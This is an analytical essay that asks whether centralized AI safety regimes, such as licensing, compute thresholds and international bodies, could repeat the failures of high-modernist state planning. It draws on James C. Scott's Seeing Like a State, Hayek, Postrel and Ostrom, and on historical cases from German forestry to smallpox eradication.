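# Could Centralized AI Safety Regimes Repeat the Failures of High-Modernist Planning?

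## The argument and the terms it uses

High-modernist planning is the attempt to remake a society, a city or a countryside according to a scientific plan imposed from above. The name comes from *Seeing Like a State* (1998), in which the political scientist James C. Scott asked why so many well-meant state schemes of the twentieth century, such as Soviet collectivization and forced villagization in Tanzania, ended in disaster. Since 2023 several writers on AI policy have made a related complaint about plans to put the most capable AI systems under central control. They fear that a safety agency could repeat the planners' errors, or gather so much power that it becomes a worse danger than the one it was meant to remove.

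The debate concerns frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A centralized regime would give one body most of the authority over rules, permission or enforcement for these models. The critics object to three kinds of proposal.

Licensing means that a developer needs official permission before training or releasing a model. Its advocates worry about abilities that nobody foresaw. The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) brought licensing to prominence as one of several options. It warned that capabilities can be unpredictable and that rules may fail to prevent severe risks if they don't require thorough testing before release.

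Compute governance regulates AI through hardware, to keep anyone from building a dangerous model undetected. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, often measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Frontier training needs so much of it that a government can monitor the chips and data centres. A government can also set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP.

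An international body would set common rules or check that states keep them. It would address the danger of a race, in which a country that restrains its own developers gains little safety because a rival's developers carry on. Jeremy Howard's essay against such schemes, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), quotes the policy researcher Yo Shavit on the need for countries to verify each other's compliance with future agreements. Shavit's paper examines monitoring mechanisms inside the chips.

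### The argument in steps

Without its historical examples, the case against a central authority runs like this:

1. Officials cannot govern what they cannot see, so they reduce the field to a few categories and numbers.
2. The reduction leaves out knowledge that matters, including much that practitioners have and could not write down if asked.
3. With one authority in charge, the resulting error applies everywhere at once. No neighbouring regulator runs a different rule, so there is nothing to compare it with.
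4. Nobody is in a position to correct it. The people who see the failure have no authority, and the people with authority read reports written in the same categories that produced the failure.

Suppose a licensing office requires a permit for any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The rule is meant to control danger, but it uses compute as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger. If an engineer then gets the same abilities from a tenth of the compute, the rule misses the new model everywhere the office has authority. The office's figures still look fine because they count only compute.

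Simplification is not enough to support the critics' argument, because every tax office and hospital simplifies, mostly without catastrophe. The critics must also show that a single authority is in charge and that no one can correct it. If a neighbouring regulator uses a different measure, or a court can overturn the rule, a bad measure is an ordinary mistake. Scott describes both conditions in *Authoritarian High Modernism*, his chapter on the planners' ideology. A single planning authority replaced many sources of invention and change, and its claim to scientific knowledge tended to shut out competing judgment.

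### Scott's terms

Legibility is the simplification of a complex reality into categories and numbers that an authority can see and act on. Scott came to the idea while trying to explain why states have so persistently tried to settle nomads and other people who move around. He concluded that the premodern state knew little about who its subjects were, what land they held or what the land yielded. Permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers all helped it find out. He compares this change to the move from straw beehives to modern ones. To take honey from a straw hive, the beekeeper usually had to drive off the bees and often destroyed the colony. Modern hives hold the wax cells in vertical frames, so the keeper can inspect the colony and take just enough honey.

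Simplifying in this way is not sinister in itself. The registers that helped states tax and conscript people also made public-health measures and poor relief possible, and Scott calls such simplifications "the unremarkable tools of modern statecraft". But a state can also use them to change what they describe. A land register with the force of law, for example, replaces complicated local customs with the forms of ownership that the register can record.

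High modernism is Scott's name for strong confidence that experts can redesign society or nature from above by scientific plan. He distinguishes it sharply from science, describing it as a faith that used the prestige of science but dropped its scepticism. It appeared on both the left and the right. An official who counts chips is making AI legible, but is a high modernist only if they also believe that the count supports a comprehensive design for how the technology should develop.

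Such designs leave out what Scott calls *metis*, a Greek word for the cunning of Odysseus. He means practical local knowledge that people gain by experience and can't easily write down as rules. One of his examples is the harbour pilot, who takes over from the captain at the port entrance after an ocean crossing. The pilot knows that port's currents, sandbars and traffic, but would be much less useful in another port. Metis matters most in situations that are similar but never identical. Formal systems also depend on it without mentioning it, which is why workers can nearly halt a factory by following its rules to the letter.

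A regime is brittle if it works until conditions change and then fails badly because the people running it cannot notice or correct its errors. It is adaptive if its officials detect errors and change the rules before the damage is large. Scott cites an account of erosion control in Japan that illustrates the adaptive approach. The forest engineer builds a check dam or two, waits to see how the valley responds, and only then decides on the next one. The term *brittle* fits the AI governance rules that *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) criticizes, which create an illusion of control while the underlying dynamics go unchecked. The paper argues that by the time the harm is visible, institutional inertia may have made real correction impossible.

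### Hayek and dispersed knowledge

Much of this resembles an older argument in economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that the facts an economy depends on are scattered among individuals, as knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine, a half-filled ship, or a skill that could be put to better use. Statistics cannot capture this knowledge, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on exactly those differences. Hayek would therefore leave the decision to the person on the spot, who needs only a little information from elsewhere and can get it from prices. When tin grows scarce, its price rises and its users economize, though hardly any of them know the cause. Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific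 knowledge available, though someone must still choose the experts. That concession bears on AI, because whether a frontier model can help to design a pathogen looks, in good part, like a scientific question.

In his introduction, Scott denies that the book is a case for unfettered markets. He describes large-scale capitalism as just as much a force for uniformity as the state, except that for capitalists "simplification must pay". Crooked Timber's *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* adds the example of commodity markets, which standardized grain, lumber and meat. The economist J. Bradford DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, nonetheless placed Scott's book at the end of the long struggle against central planning by the Austrian school, to which Hayek belonged. In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu reads Hayek as an advocate of decentralization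 in general and points out that a few very large companies, whose business is to centralize information, lead the development of AI. On that reading, keeping knowledge and decisions dispersed may require more regulation.

### Who makes the argument

Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, objects above all to concentrated power. Someone who has the full model can do far more with it than someone who uses it through a restricted service. He thinks rules that confine full models to a few companies would create an imbalance of power too severe for a society to survive.

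Dean Ball starts from Scott's idea of legibility in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), published in his policy newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He treats the thresholds as an attempt to make AI legible to a government that generative AI had caught off guard, and he doubts they will stay useful for long. He adds that Scott did not think legibility was good or bad in itself.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked on safety and governance, uses a different precedent, environmentalism. In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Ngo (2025) warned an audience from his own movement that it now operates at a scale where good intentions can do enormous harm. He said environmentalists caused climate change by blocking nuclear power, and he also blamed them for the obstruction of golden rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A. He argued that safety advocates might do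 comparable damage. Blocking openly available models could stall research into how models work inside, and centralizing power over AI could set the stage for the takeover that safety advocates fear. Ngo called these slides deliberately provocative, asked listeners to take them at about 80 percent strength, and did not argue the causal claims at length, so the claims are more useful as a list of things to check than as evidence. His earlier post, *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, describes a mechanism in which attempts to control other people backfire, making the would-be controllers more worried and leading them to seek more control.

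In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Helen Toner (2025), who sat on OpenAI's board until late 2023, draws on Virginia Postrel rather than Scott or Hayek. In *The Future & Its Enemies*, Postrel (1998) proposed replacing the distinction between left and right with one between stasis and dynamism. She uses "stasis" for a controlled, uniform society that "changes only with permission from some central authority", and "dynamism" for an open-ended society in which people try things under predictable rules and progress comes from directions nobody planned.

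Postrel divides supporters of stasis into reactionaries, who want stability, and technocrats, who want control and closely resemble Scott's planners. Her example is the Nixon administration's 1974 plan for gasoline rationing, which would have limited drivers to 41 gallons a month, or 37 in cities with fair public transport and 33 in cities with good public transport. She objects to the assumption that officials in Washington could know the right limits. Dynamism also requires rules. In Toner's summary, dynamist rules let people act on their own knowledge, apply to simple units that people can combine in many ways, allow commitments that others can enforce, protect criticism and competition, and leave room for groups to build more specific rules inside the general ones. Toner thinks that some policies favoured by the AI safety community, including licensing, fail this test, but insists that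 the dangers behind them are real.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses Scott's argument to explain why spreading decision rights across many centres can succeed where a single planning centre cannot.

These writers disagree about what would go wrong. Ball's objection is about knowledge, since he expects the regulator to measure the wrong thing. Howard's is about power, and it would hold even if the regulator measured perfectly. Acemoglu's column illustrates the difference with the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, which he attributes to what Stalin chose to do with sufficient information, not to any failure of calculation. The two objections call for different remedies. A better metric would not stop an agency from abusing its position, and courts and elections can restrain an agency for years without anyone noticing that its metric is out of date.

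### What an authority can centralize

The word "centralized" also covers several arrangements that critics often treat as one. A single body may collect information about who is training which model and what has gone wrong. It may write the rules and enforce them through inspections, fines or closures. Under licensing, it may also decide whether a developer can train or release a given model. In the most centralized arrangement, a single project may develop the models itself, with everyone else excluded.

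A government can take on any of these functions without taking on the others. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The order centralized information about these models but left developers to decide whether to train them. Ball doubts that thresholds should trigger regulation, but he would accept reporting duties for the largest models. Howard wants compulsory disclosure when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, and Toner counts transparency among the measures that fit a dynamist outlook. All three resist requirements for central permission. Toner also resists central development, and she questions the long-standing assumption among safety advocates that fewer leading projects, perhaps only one, would be safer.

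Defenders of central authority also favour it only for certain functions. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a proposal for balancing power among states, companies, people and AI systems, gives the centre the job of preventing catastrophe and dangerous concentrations of power. It suggests measures such as an oversight body that can audit and sanction, legal duties of loyalty for those who deploy AI, and publicly owned AI infrastructure that would keep states and citizens from depending entirely on private firms.

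Each function can also be more or less centralized. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns AI in streets and other public spaces, criticizes central regulation as slow and neglectful of local knowledge. Under its proposal, national law would still set minimum protections and risk categories, and residents would negotiate the rest through local institutions.

The alternative to a single authority is usually called polycentric governance, in which several formally independent centres of authority overlap and take account of one another. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, the political economist Elinor Ostrom (2009) cited large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and of forests around the world that challenge the presumption that governments always manage such resources better than their users do. Polycentric governance differs from decentralization in the everyday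 sense, where a centre hands out some of its authority and can presumably take it back. Three agencies that have separate legal mandates and read one another's findings are a polycentric system even if they are all in the same capital, while a licensing agency with twelve regional offices is still one authority.

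## What failed in the large state schemes, and under which conditions

*Seeing Like a State* bases its case against central planning mainly on four histories: scientific forestry in Germany, the collectivization of Soviet farming, the forced resettlement of Tanzanians into villages and the building of Brasília. In each, officials simplified something complicated and then tried to make it match the simplification. The harm ranged from poorer timber to millions of deaths.

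### German scientific forestry

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony worried that they were running out of wood and had trouble predicting what their forests would earn. They usually divided a forest into as many plots as the trees took years to grow, and cut one plot a year. Because the plots held very different trees, the yields were erratic.

Between about 1765 and 1800, foresters developed a better way to estimate the timber in a forest. Scott describes how Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had assistants walk across a sample plot in a line, marking every tree with a nail whose colour showed which of five sizes it was. Beckmann then used the number of nails left over to work out how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained. With the resulting tables, a forester could estimate a whole forest's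 timber and revenue without leaving the office.

After measuring the forest, the foresters changed it to suit their tables. They cleared away underbrush and dead wood, and replaced mixed woodland, about three-quarters of it broadleaf, with straight rows of conifers of a single age, favouring Norway spruce. The tables covered timber but not fodder, thatch, kindling, medicinal bark or grazing, so the accounts did not record the peasants' loss of these things. They also left out the fungi, insects and rotting wood that build soil, a process nobody understood well.

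The first spruce crop grew well, reversing the decline in the wood supply and raising the return on the land. The second grew worse because the first had fed on soil that the old forest had built up. Pests that specialized in spruce had whole forests to feed on, and storms could flatten stands of same-aged trees. A forester whom Scott quotes estimated that production fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce, and said that the damage took about a century to show clearly.

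That delay is the main reason nobody corrected the error sooner. A single crop could take eighty years to mature, so the foresters who planted the first crop were dead before anyone could measure the second. The profits were also so good that few foresters wanted mixed woods back, and forestry schools in Europe and the United States taught the German method. Later foresters put up nest boxes to replace hollow trees and had schoolchildren tend ant colonies, but they still planted a single species of conifer.

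The forestry story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The loss of 20 to 30 percent is relative to the first spruce crop, so it does not show that the later crops yielded less timber than the overcut woods they replaced. The economist Paul Seabright complained in his 1999 review of the book for the *London Review of Books* that Scott never says whether Germany would have been better off without scientific forestry.

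The historian Joachim Radkau has also argued that rulers exaggerated the wood shortage, partly to justify taking control of forests. Scott says that the word *Waldsterben* (forest death) entered German to describe the worst cases of failed monoculture, but it became a household word around 1980 because of alarm over acid rain. Foresters were able to recognize the problems with monoculture themselves, though very slowly. Karl Gayer, a professor of forestry in Munich, published a well-known case for mixed forests in 1886.

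### Soviet collectivization

Collectivization began as a fight over grain. Stalin needed it to feed a growing industrial workforce and to pay for imported machinery. From 1928 the state demanded grain at about a fifth of the market price, and the peasants held it back. Late in 1929 the leadership decided on total collectivization. It sent out 25,000 Communists from the towns, with the power to seize grain, arrest resisters and force households into collective farms.

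The planners imagined these farms as grain factories. In one western district they divided an 80,000-hectare scheme into 32 equal squares, one for each collective farm, and ignored the villages, rivers, hills and swamps. An official in the Urals complained to Moscow that twelve agronomists had spent twenty days planning a commune that did not exist, without once going into the fields. Non-Communists shared this faith in scale. In December 1928 three Americans spent two weeks in a Chicago hotel room planning a Soviet wheat farm of about 500,000 acres. The resulting farm, near Rostov-on-Don, produced a lot of wheat in its early years but was an economic failure.

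The officials who wrote the sowing orders generally didn't know which meadow fed the cattle or which field flooded, though the peasants did. Officials ordered one collective farm to plough up the meadows and open land its livestock depended on. They gave another a target that counted private plots and quicksand as hayfields.

In 1931 the Soviet state took roughly 63 percent of the harvest. More than half of the country's livestock was slaughtered during the collectivization campaign, and famine followed. In 1998 Scott gave a range of 3 or 4 million to more than 20 million deaths from the campaign and the famine together. Most later estimates of deaths from the famine alone fall between about five and nine million. For the next half-century, the yields of many crops stagnated or stayed below those of the 1920s.

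People close to the disaster could see it. The novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to Stalin that peasants along the Don were near starvation, and Stalin answered that they were waging a quiet war on the Soviet state. A leader who takes hunger for sabotage will treat each report of failure as a reason to use more force. Farms also had reason to hide what they produced, because meeting a quota brought a higher one. The state had meanwhile broken up the village commune, through which peasants had organized resistance.

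The leaders also did not regard the system as a complete failure. It was bad at growing food, but it gave them grain and control of the countryside. Private plots and illegal trade made up for some of its waste, which helped it last for sixty years.

The political scientist Russell Hardin thought that collectivization failed because of bad incentives, not neglect of local knowledge. Scott's own evidence fits either explanation. The collective farms did reasonably well with wheat and other grains, which need little care between sowing and harvest. They did badly with fruit, vegetables and eggs, most of which came from tiny private plots. Scott points to the skill and attention that raspberries need, but people also work harder on a plot when they can keep what it grows. Acemoglu's point holds for the famine, which confiscation and terror explain better than ignorance does. Ignorance is a more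 plausible explanation for the decades of poor yields.

### Forced villages in Tanzania

Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, had kinder aims. At independence about 11 million of the country's 12 million rural people lived in scattered homesteads. Nyerere thought the state could provide schools, clinics, clean water and tractors only if these people moved into villages. At first he insisted that the moves be voluntary. In December 1973 he made village living compulsory, and by 1976 the campaign had moved at least five million people.

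Officials reported their progress in numbers of people moved and villages created. They counted a site with surveyors' stakes and some families just unloaded from a truck as one village, the same as a working community. They favored sites along main roads, which they could easily reach and inspect. About 60 percent of the new villages were on semiarid land that could not support permanent farming. Farmers who had planted several crops together, or moved with the seasons, now had to walk long distances to their fields and could no longer guard them against pests.

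The campaign badly disrupted farming. Tanzania spent 1.2 billion shillings on imported food from 1973 to 1975, which Nyerere said was enough to buy every family a cow. Drought also struck in those years, so the campaign caused only part of that expense. Crowding people and animals together also helped spread cholera and livestock disease.

A district official later said he gave up a plan to move people selectively because reports came in that Mara Region had nearly finished before his own district had started, and nobody wanted to lag behind. Nyerere, who saw the campaign largely through such reports, told his party that some 13 million people now lived in 7,684 villages. He learned that officials had burned houses and chosen sites without water, and acknowledged this publicly, but denied that these cases were typical.

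The government had also destroyed an example it could have learned from. The Ruvuma Development Association united fifteen communal villages that young party activists had started on their own from 1960 onward. Nyerere had held up one of these villages as a model. When the state ordered every family to grow an acre of tobacco, the villagers protested that it was hard work for no profit. In 1968 the government banned the association and seized its assets.

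What little correction there was came from ordinary people. They slipped away from the new villages, traded illegally, and neglected the communal fields until officials divided many of the fields into household plots. Scott thinks this evasion, along with the state's weakness and its unwillingness to copy Stalin, made the campaign much less destructive than it would have been if carried out as designed.

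### Brasília

Juscelino Kubitschek, Brazil's president from 1956 to 1961, personally championed the building of Brasília. Lucio Costa won the design competition in 1957 with rough sketches. The site was empty, about 1,000 kilometres from Rio de Janeiro, and the state planning agency controlled all the land, so the planners had no existing owners or neighbourhoods to work around.

Brasília's planners designed for a standard resident who needed a certain amount of housing, sunlight and green space. They put homes, offices, shops and traffic in separate zones, and gave each residential block of roughly 360 apartments its own nursery and elementary school. They left out the ordinary street life of Brazilian cities, in which people do several things in one place and meet by chance. Residents complained that the city had no street corners, and coined the word *brasilite* for the malaise of living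 there.

The planners had also given little thought to the more than 60,000 workers who built the city, expecting them to leave afterwards. The workers stayed, occupied land, and organized to demand services and secure title to it. Because Brazil had competitive elections at the time, politicians wanted their votes. By 1980, 75 percent of the population lived in settlements that the plan had not anticipated, and the planned city had less than half of its projected 557,000 residents.

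The plan failed more than the city did. The poor had long commutes and the centre was dull, but people who disliked the design could build around it and press the government to recognize what they had built. The concrete centre was much harder to change.

### Scott's four conditions

Scott concludes that a full disaster needs four things together:

1. **Administrative ordering.** The state makes society or nature legible to its officials.
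2. **High-modernist ideology.** Its leaders want to use that legibility for a comprehensive redesign.
3. **An authoritarian state.** It is willing and able to use its full coercive power to carry out the design.
4. **A weak civil society.** The people affected lack the means to resist, often after war, revolution or economic collapse.

Scott blames the failures on a combination of conditions, and says he is not making a blanket case against bureaucratic planning or even high-modernist ideology. He thinks planners' ambition could spur reform where they had to negotiate with organized citizens. He also grants that many of the schemes replaced social orders so unjust that almost anything might have seemed an improvement.

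Ethiopia provides a fifth test case. From 1985 its military government moved peasants into villages on a plan much like Tanzania's, which its officials had visited Tanzania to study. It used the army far more than Tanzania had, and claimed to have settled 4.6 million people in little over a year. Scott attributes hundreds of thousands of deaths to the government's rural policy, though drought and war make it uncertain exactly how many the policy caused.

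| Scheme | State coercion | Means of resistance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German forestry | Limited; large forests were hard to police | Peasants kept grazing animals and taking wood | Excellent first crop, weaker later ones |
| Brasília | Limited | Squatters organized and voted | Most residents lived outside the plan |
| Tanzania | Militia, army, burned houses | One-party state, but people could evade it | Disrupted farming, food imports |
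| Ethiopia | Military removals, often over long distances | Very little until rebels brought the regime down | Mass deaths, along with drought and war |
| Soviet Union | Deportation and execution | The state crushed revolts | Famine, millions of deaths |

All five schemes involved simplification and a good deal of high-modernist confidence. The harm rose with coercion and with the helplessness of the people affected, as Scott's account predicts. But the schemes also differed in what was at stake. A scheme that takes over the food supply can cause a famine, while a badly designed capital city does not, under any form of government. Tanzania and Ethiopia are the most useful comparison because their plans were so similar.

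The condition of a weak civil society can also become circular if civil society is judged strong whenever people stop a scheme and weak whenever they don't. Testing the condition requires checking beforehand for things like independent courts, a free press, opposition parties and the freedom to leave. Some of these also provide information. In Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world*, Henry Farrell credits Scott with treating democracy as both a check on bureaucracy and an alternative source of knowledge. Farrell regrets that Scott never developed this into a general alternative, since hardly anyone, peasants included, wants to return to a society run on peasant knowledge.

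### What a collection of failures can prove

Seabright's main objection is that Scott uses the word "failed" in two senses. A scheme may fall short of its most enthusiastic supporters' hopes, as nearly all schemes do, or it may do so much harm that the world would have been better off without it. Soviet collectivization failed in the second sense. Modern scientific agriculture, which Scott also criticizes, has caused environmental problems, but it has also fed an enormous number of people. Seabright thinks Scott occasionally acknowledges such achievements but still discusses the failures as though they were all alike.

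He also suspects that readers enjoy seeing experts humbled. He tells of a couple in the Languedoc who knew nothing about making wine, followed the advice of two professors, and made a wine that critics compared to great Bordeaux. When he starts telling the story, nobody expects it to end well. As a more serious example, he notes that infant mortality fell because modern hygiene replaced folk practices, some of them deadly, such as cutting umbilical cords with dirty sickles.

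The psychiatrist Scott Alexander raises similar doubts in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017). The old cities whose street life James Scott admires had life expectancies in the forties, and scientific farming saved millions of lives. *a review of seeing like a state in six tweets* faults Scott for ignoring the Green Revolution, which spread high-yield crops through poor countries. Alexander instead thinks Scott concedes such successes, but that after all the concessions it is hard to tell how much of his argument remains.

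Alexander sees value in metis. He says psychiatric patients often know things about their own illness that aren't in the guidelines. But he sets stories about wise farmers beside stories about people who refuse vaccines, and he finds no clear rule for telling the two kinds of case apart in advance. Japan's Meiji Restoration, the rapid modernization that began in 1868, also troubles him because it swept away much of the old society at once and was, in his judgment, wildly successful.

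Behind these objections is a problem of selection. The political scientist David Laitin criticized Scott for choosing confirming cases from the whole of history with little attempt to weigh the others. Suppose that every planning disaster involved simplified categories. That tells us how common simplification is among disasters, but a person judging a new scheme wants to know how common disasters are among schemes that simplify. The two are related by Bayes' rule:

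P(disaster | feature) = P(feature | disaster) × P(disaster) / P(feature)

To learn which features of a scheme are dangerous, researchers have to count the schemes that had those features and turned out fine. Histories of the disasters don't include that count. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 government schemes end in disaster, and all 10 relied on simplified categories and met all of Scott's conditions. If 950 of the 1,000 schemes relied on simplified categories, the risk among them is 10 in 950, hardly more than the 10 in 1,000 for schemes in general. If only 40 schemes met all of Scott's conditions, the risk among them is one in four.

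A collection of disasters can test Scott's claim that all four conditions are necessary, since one clear disaster that lacked any of them would refute it. His method cannot show how likely a scheme that meets all four is to fail, though the Meiji case suggests that failure is not certain even for very forceful programmes.

### How smallpox eradication changed its method

Scott himself lists tasks that suit central coordination, including flood control, space exploration and epidemic control. For epidemics, he wants a centre of experts who analyse standard reports from hundreds of local units. The smallpox campaign had such a centre and succeeded after changing its main method.

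In 1959 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the goal of eradicating smallpox, but they provided little money for it. In 1967 the WHO began an intensified programme under the American epidemiologist Donald Henderson. Smallpox was then infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year and killing about two million. The plan relied mainly on mass vaccination, with a target of at least 80 percent of the population, but also called for better reporting of cases.

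Such a target is reasonable under a simple model that assumes immune people are evenly mixed with everyone else. In that model, if one patient would infect R people in a population without immunity, an outbreak shrinks once the immune share exceeds 1 − 1/R, which is 80 percent for R = 5. But in India, vaccinators with quotas to fill went to the people who were easiest to find, such as schoolchildren, and vaccinated many of them repeatedly. The number of vaccinations was a proxy for progress against the disease, and it could rise for years while the virus kept circulating among the people the vaccinators missed.

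The alternative arose in December 1966, when William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, faced a smallpox outbreak with too little vaccine for everyone. He asked missionaries with two-way radios to find out which villages had cases. His team vaccinated people in those villages, and then in the places where the virus was most likely to spread next through family ties and market visits. Within about six months smallpox had disappeared from the area, although only about half the people there had received the vaccine.

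This method, which became known as surveillance and containment, was to find every case quickly, isolate the patient, and vaccinate the people around them. It suited smallpox unusually well because the rash was easy to recognize, the virus had no animal host, and vaccination in the first few days after exposure could still prevent the disease. Henderson's office promoted the method across West and Central Africa and then in Asia, while mass vaccination continued in many places.

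In India, the smallpox campaign had to continue while its reported results got worse. In the autumn of 1973, health workers began searching house to house, showing people a picture of the rash. They quickly found thousands of cases that the normal reports had missed, which made the official figures much worse. During the epidemic of 1974, the health minister of Bihar wanted to return to mass vaccination, but physicians working on the campaign persuaded him to give them more time. India had its last case in May 1975. The world's last natural infection was in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

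The centre still set standards for heat-resistant freeze-dried vaccine, arranged for laboratories to test it, and promoted a forked needle that used less vaccine and took only minutes to learn. But it could not command governments, so national programmes adapted the method to their own conditions. The campaign also involved coercion in South Asia, where some containment teams vaccinated people by force.

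A single success picked because it is instructive is weak evidence for the same reason that Scott's failures are. The WHO's campaign against malaria provides a comparison. It began in 1955 and relied largely on spraying houses with the insecticide DDT. Mosquitoes became resistant, the standard plan suited many places badly, and in 1969 the WHO gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in the near term. Malaria is much harder to eradicate, so method cannot explain the whole difference. But the same organization, with similar ambitions, produced both results within 25 years. A reader who knew only that an international body had set a global target could not have predicted which campaign would succeed.

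### Questions to ask of any scheme

These histories suggest some questions to ask before a scheme starts, a regime for AI included:

1. **What do officials count, and can the number improve while the real problem gets worse?** Tanzania counted villages. The smallpox campaign did better once it concentrated on finding cases.
2. **How soon would a mistake show?** Spruce took decades, and a missed case of smallpox a few weeks.
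3. **What happens to a person who reports bad news?** Look for an actual case in which someone did so and the policy changed.
4. **Can the people who bear the cost stop the scheme or leave it?** Courts, elections and a free press count only if they can act before the damage is done.
5. **Do the people in charge benefit even if the scheme fails at its stated purpose?** Stalin got his grain, and so had little reason to stop.
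6. **How much does the work vary from place to place?** Wheat tolerates a standard routine better than raspberries do.
7. **Is anyone allowed to try another method, and does the centre look at the results?** Foege's method spread across two continents, while Tanzania banned the Ruvuma villages' association.
8. **Which parts would be hard to undo?** A government can change a quota in a day, but not a forest or a city.
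9. **What would happen without the scheme?** Smallpox was killing about two million people a year, so doing nothing was also a dangerous choice.

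## Checking whether AI oversight meets those conditions

Any agency that oversees AI has to make the field legible to its officials, so Scott's condition of administrative ordering always holds. His other conditions were a high-modernist ideology, an authoritarian state and a weak civil society. Whether they hold depends on what the agency is allowed to do and where it operates.

### What officials can see

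Officials who want to restrict dangerous models cannot measure danger directly. They can count chips, test scores and completed risk assessments, but a model can be dangerous even when all of these look fine. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses invented scenes to show what might follow. In one, a regulator delays a model because it is worse than its predecessor at recognizing people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. An engineer on the company's safety team thinks this hardly matters and wants to study abilities that nobody has explored properly. Her manager tells her to work only on getting the model approved or lose her job. In another scene, a small group that studies the inner workings of models cannot get permission to use enough computing power. Large AI companies and defence contractors get permission easily, using a form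 designed around their usual requests.

The post offers these scenes as archetypes and doesn't predict that all of them will happen. They show that the mechanism is coherent, but not how common it would be. As real parallels, the post briefly cites research ethics boards and an American environmental law whose exemptions speed up oil and gas projects but don't cover many similar renewable ones.

AI also changes much faster than a forest. A category can go out of date within months, but evidence against it can appear just as quickly, whereas the spruce foresters waited a century. Fast change makes a regulator wrong more often, but each error need not last longer if someone is checking for errors and officials can change the rules quickly.

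Knowledge of AI is spread widely. Developers know how they trained a model, users discover what it does in a hospital or a bank, and outside researchers find faults that neither group was looking for. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues that more computing power would not let a planner gather such knowledge. Its example is a bank manager who senses that something is wrong while a business owner asks for more time on a loan, but could not list the cues. A system trained on records of such meetings would learn only from what someone had chosen to record, and would not detect when the categories in those records stopped fitting. The essay also includes a counterexample to its argument, which is that the philosopher Michael Polanyi thought no theory could replace a driver's skill, yet cars now drive themselves.

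Running an economy is a much larger task than deciding whether a model is safe to release, so only part of this argument applies to AI oversight. The point about categories still applies, because safety tests cover the dangers their designers thought of.

In one respect, AI is a harder case than Scott's. Russian peasants knew which fields flooded, and the planners could have asked them, but nobody has comparable knowledge of a new frontier model. In Programmable Mutter, Farrell calls large language models "powerful but incomprehensible". He thinks they are neither metis nor *techne*, Scott's word for knowledge that people can write down as exact rules. A regulator could consult every developer, user and researcher, learn a great deal, and still miss the danger.

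### Forbidding some acts and redesigning a society

Scott's planners decided where people should live and what they should grow. A licensing agency has a narrower job. If it refuses a permit for one model, it doesn't decide how schools, hospitals or programmers use the others, and the developer can build something else. The US executive order of June 2026 was narrower still. It called for early government access to models but explicitly did not require licences.

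However, enough prohibitions can amount to a design. In the LessWrong post's hypothetical example, a law forbids training above a certain amount of compute without a licence. Useful openly available models disappear, everyone has to buy from a few large companies, and those companies end up running much of the economy, though no official planned it.

Some safety advocates do have a particular future in mind. Toner says people in AI safety circles often ask each other for their "theory of victory". The vast majority of the theories she has heard involve a single project that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. Their proponents usually leave the question of what happens after that for later. An agency that adopted such a theory would be much closer to high modernism than one that tests models for specific dangers.

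### Who can resist

The companies that a frontier AI agency would regulate are among the richest in the world. Unlike Soviet peasants, they can sue, lobby, talk to journalists or move abroad. In another of the LessWrong scenes, the United States bans most AI work and a few of its researchers move to India and Australia. Within four years the technology is back to its earlier level, but in countries that care less about safety.

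This makes a Soviet-style disaster unlikely, but it creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which the companies steer the agency. Small developers, outside researchers and the public, who would suffer if a dangerous model got out, have much less influence. The agency could face powerful opposition and still never hear from the people who know about a problem.

Courts, elections and a free press still work in many of the countries concerned. They do not constrain the government in China, which also has leading AI developers, and an international body would have no voters. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, by Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade, notes that even democratic governments often ignored inconvenient complaints about their categories, especially from marginalized groups.

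The financial crisis of 2008 may be a closer precedent than collectivization. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes how central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables. The economy looked stable by those measures while trouble built up in the housing market, which the banks paid little attention to. The regulated firms were rich, the press was free and governments faced elections, so legibility can fail badly without an authoritarian state. Still, the crisis was far less deadly than the Soviet famine, and voters could remove the governments in charge.

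### Errors that nobody can undo

Scott's remedy for planners' mistakes is to take small steps, watch what happens and correct course. The most serious reply to the critics is that this works only if someone survives to make the correction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, about risks that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He called a reactive approach to them "unworkable" because there is no opportunity to learn from errors. He argued that people must foresee the danger and pay for prevention before the first case occurs.

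Irreversible harm also changes the value of having many independent decision-makers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of 100 developers independently has a 1 percent chance of releasing something catastrophic by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 63%

If the harm is recoverable, those developers are running 100 experiments and everyone can learn from the failures, but an irrecoverable failure leaves no chance to apply the lesson. A reviewer who caught half of the mistakes would lower the chance of at least one failure to about 39 percent. A reviewer who caught none would not lower it, so the case for central review depends on how good the reviewer is.

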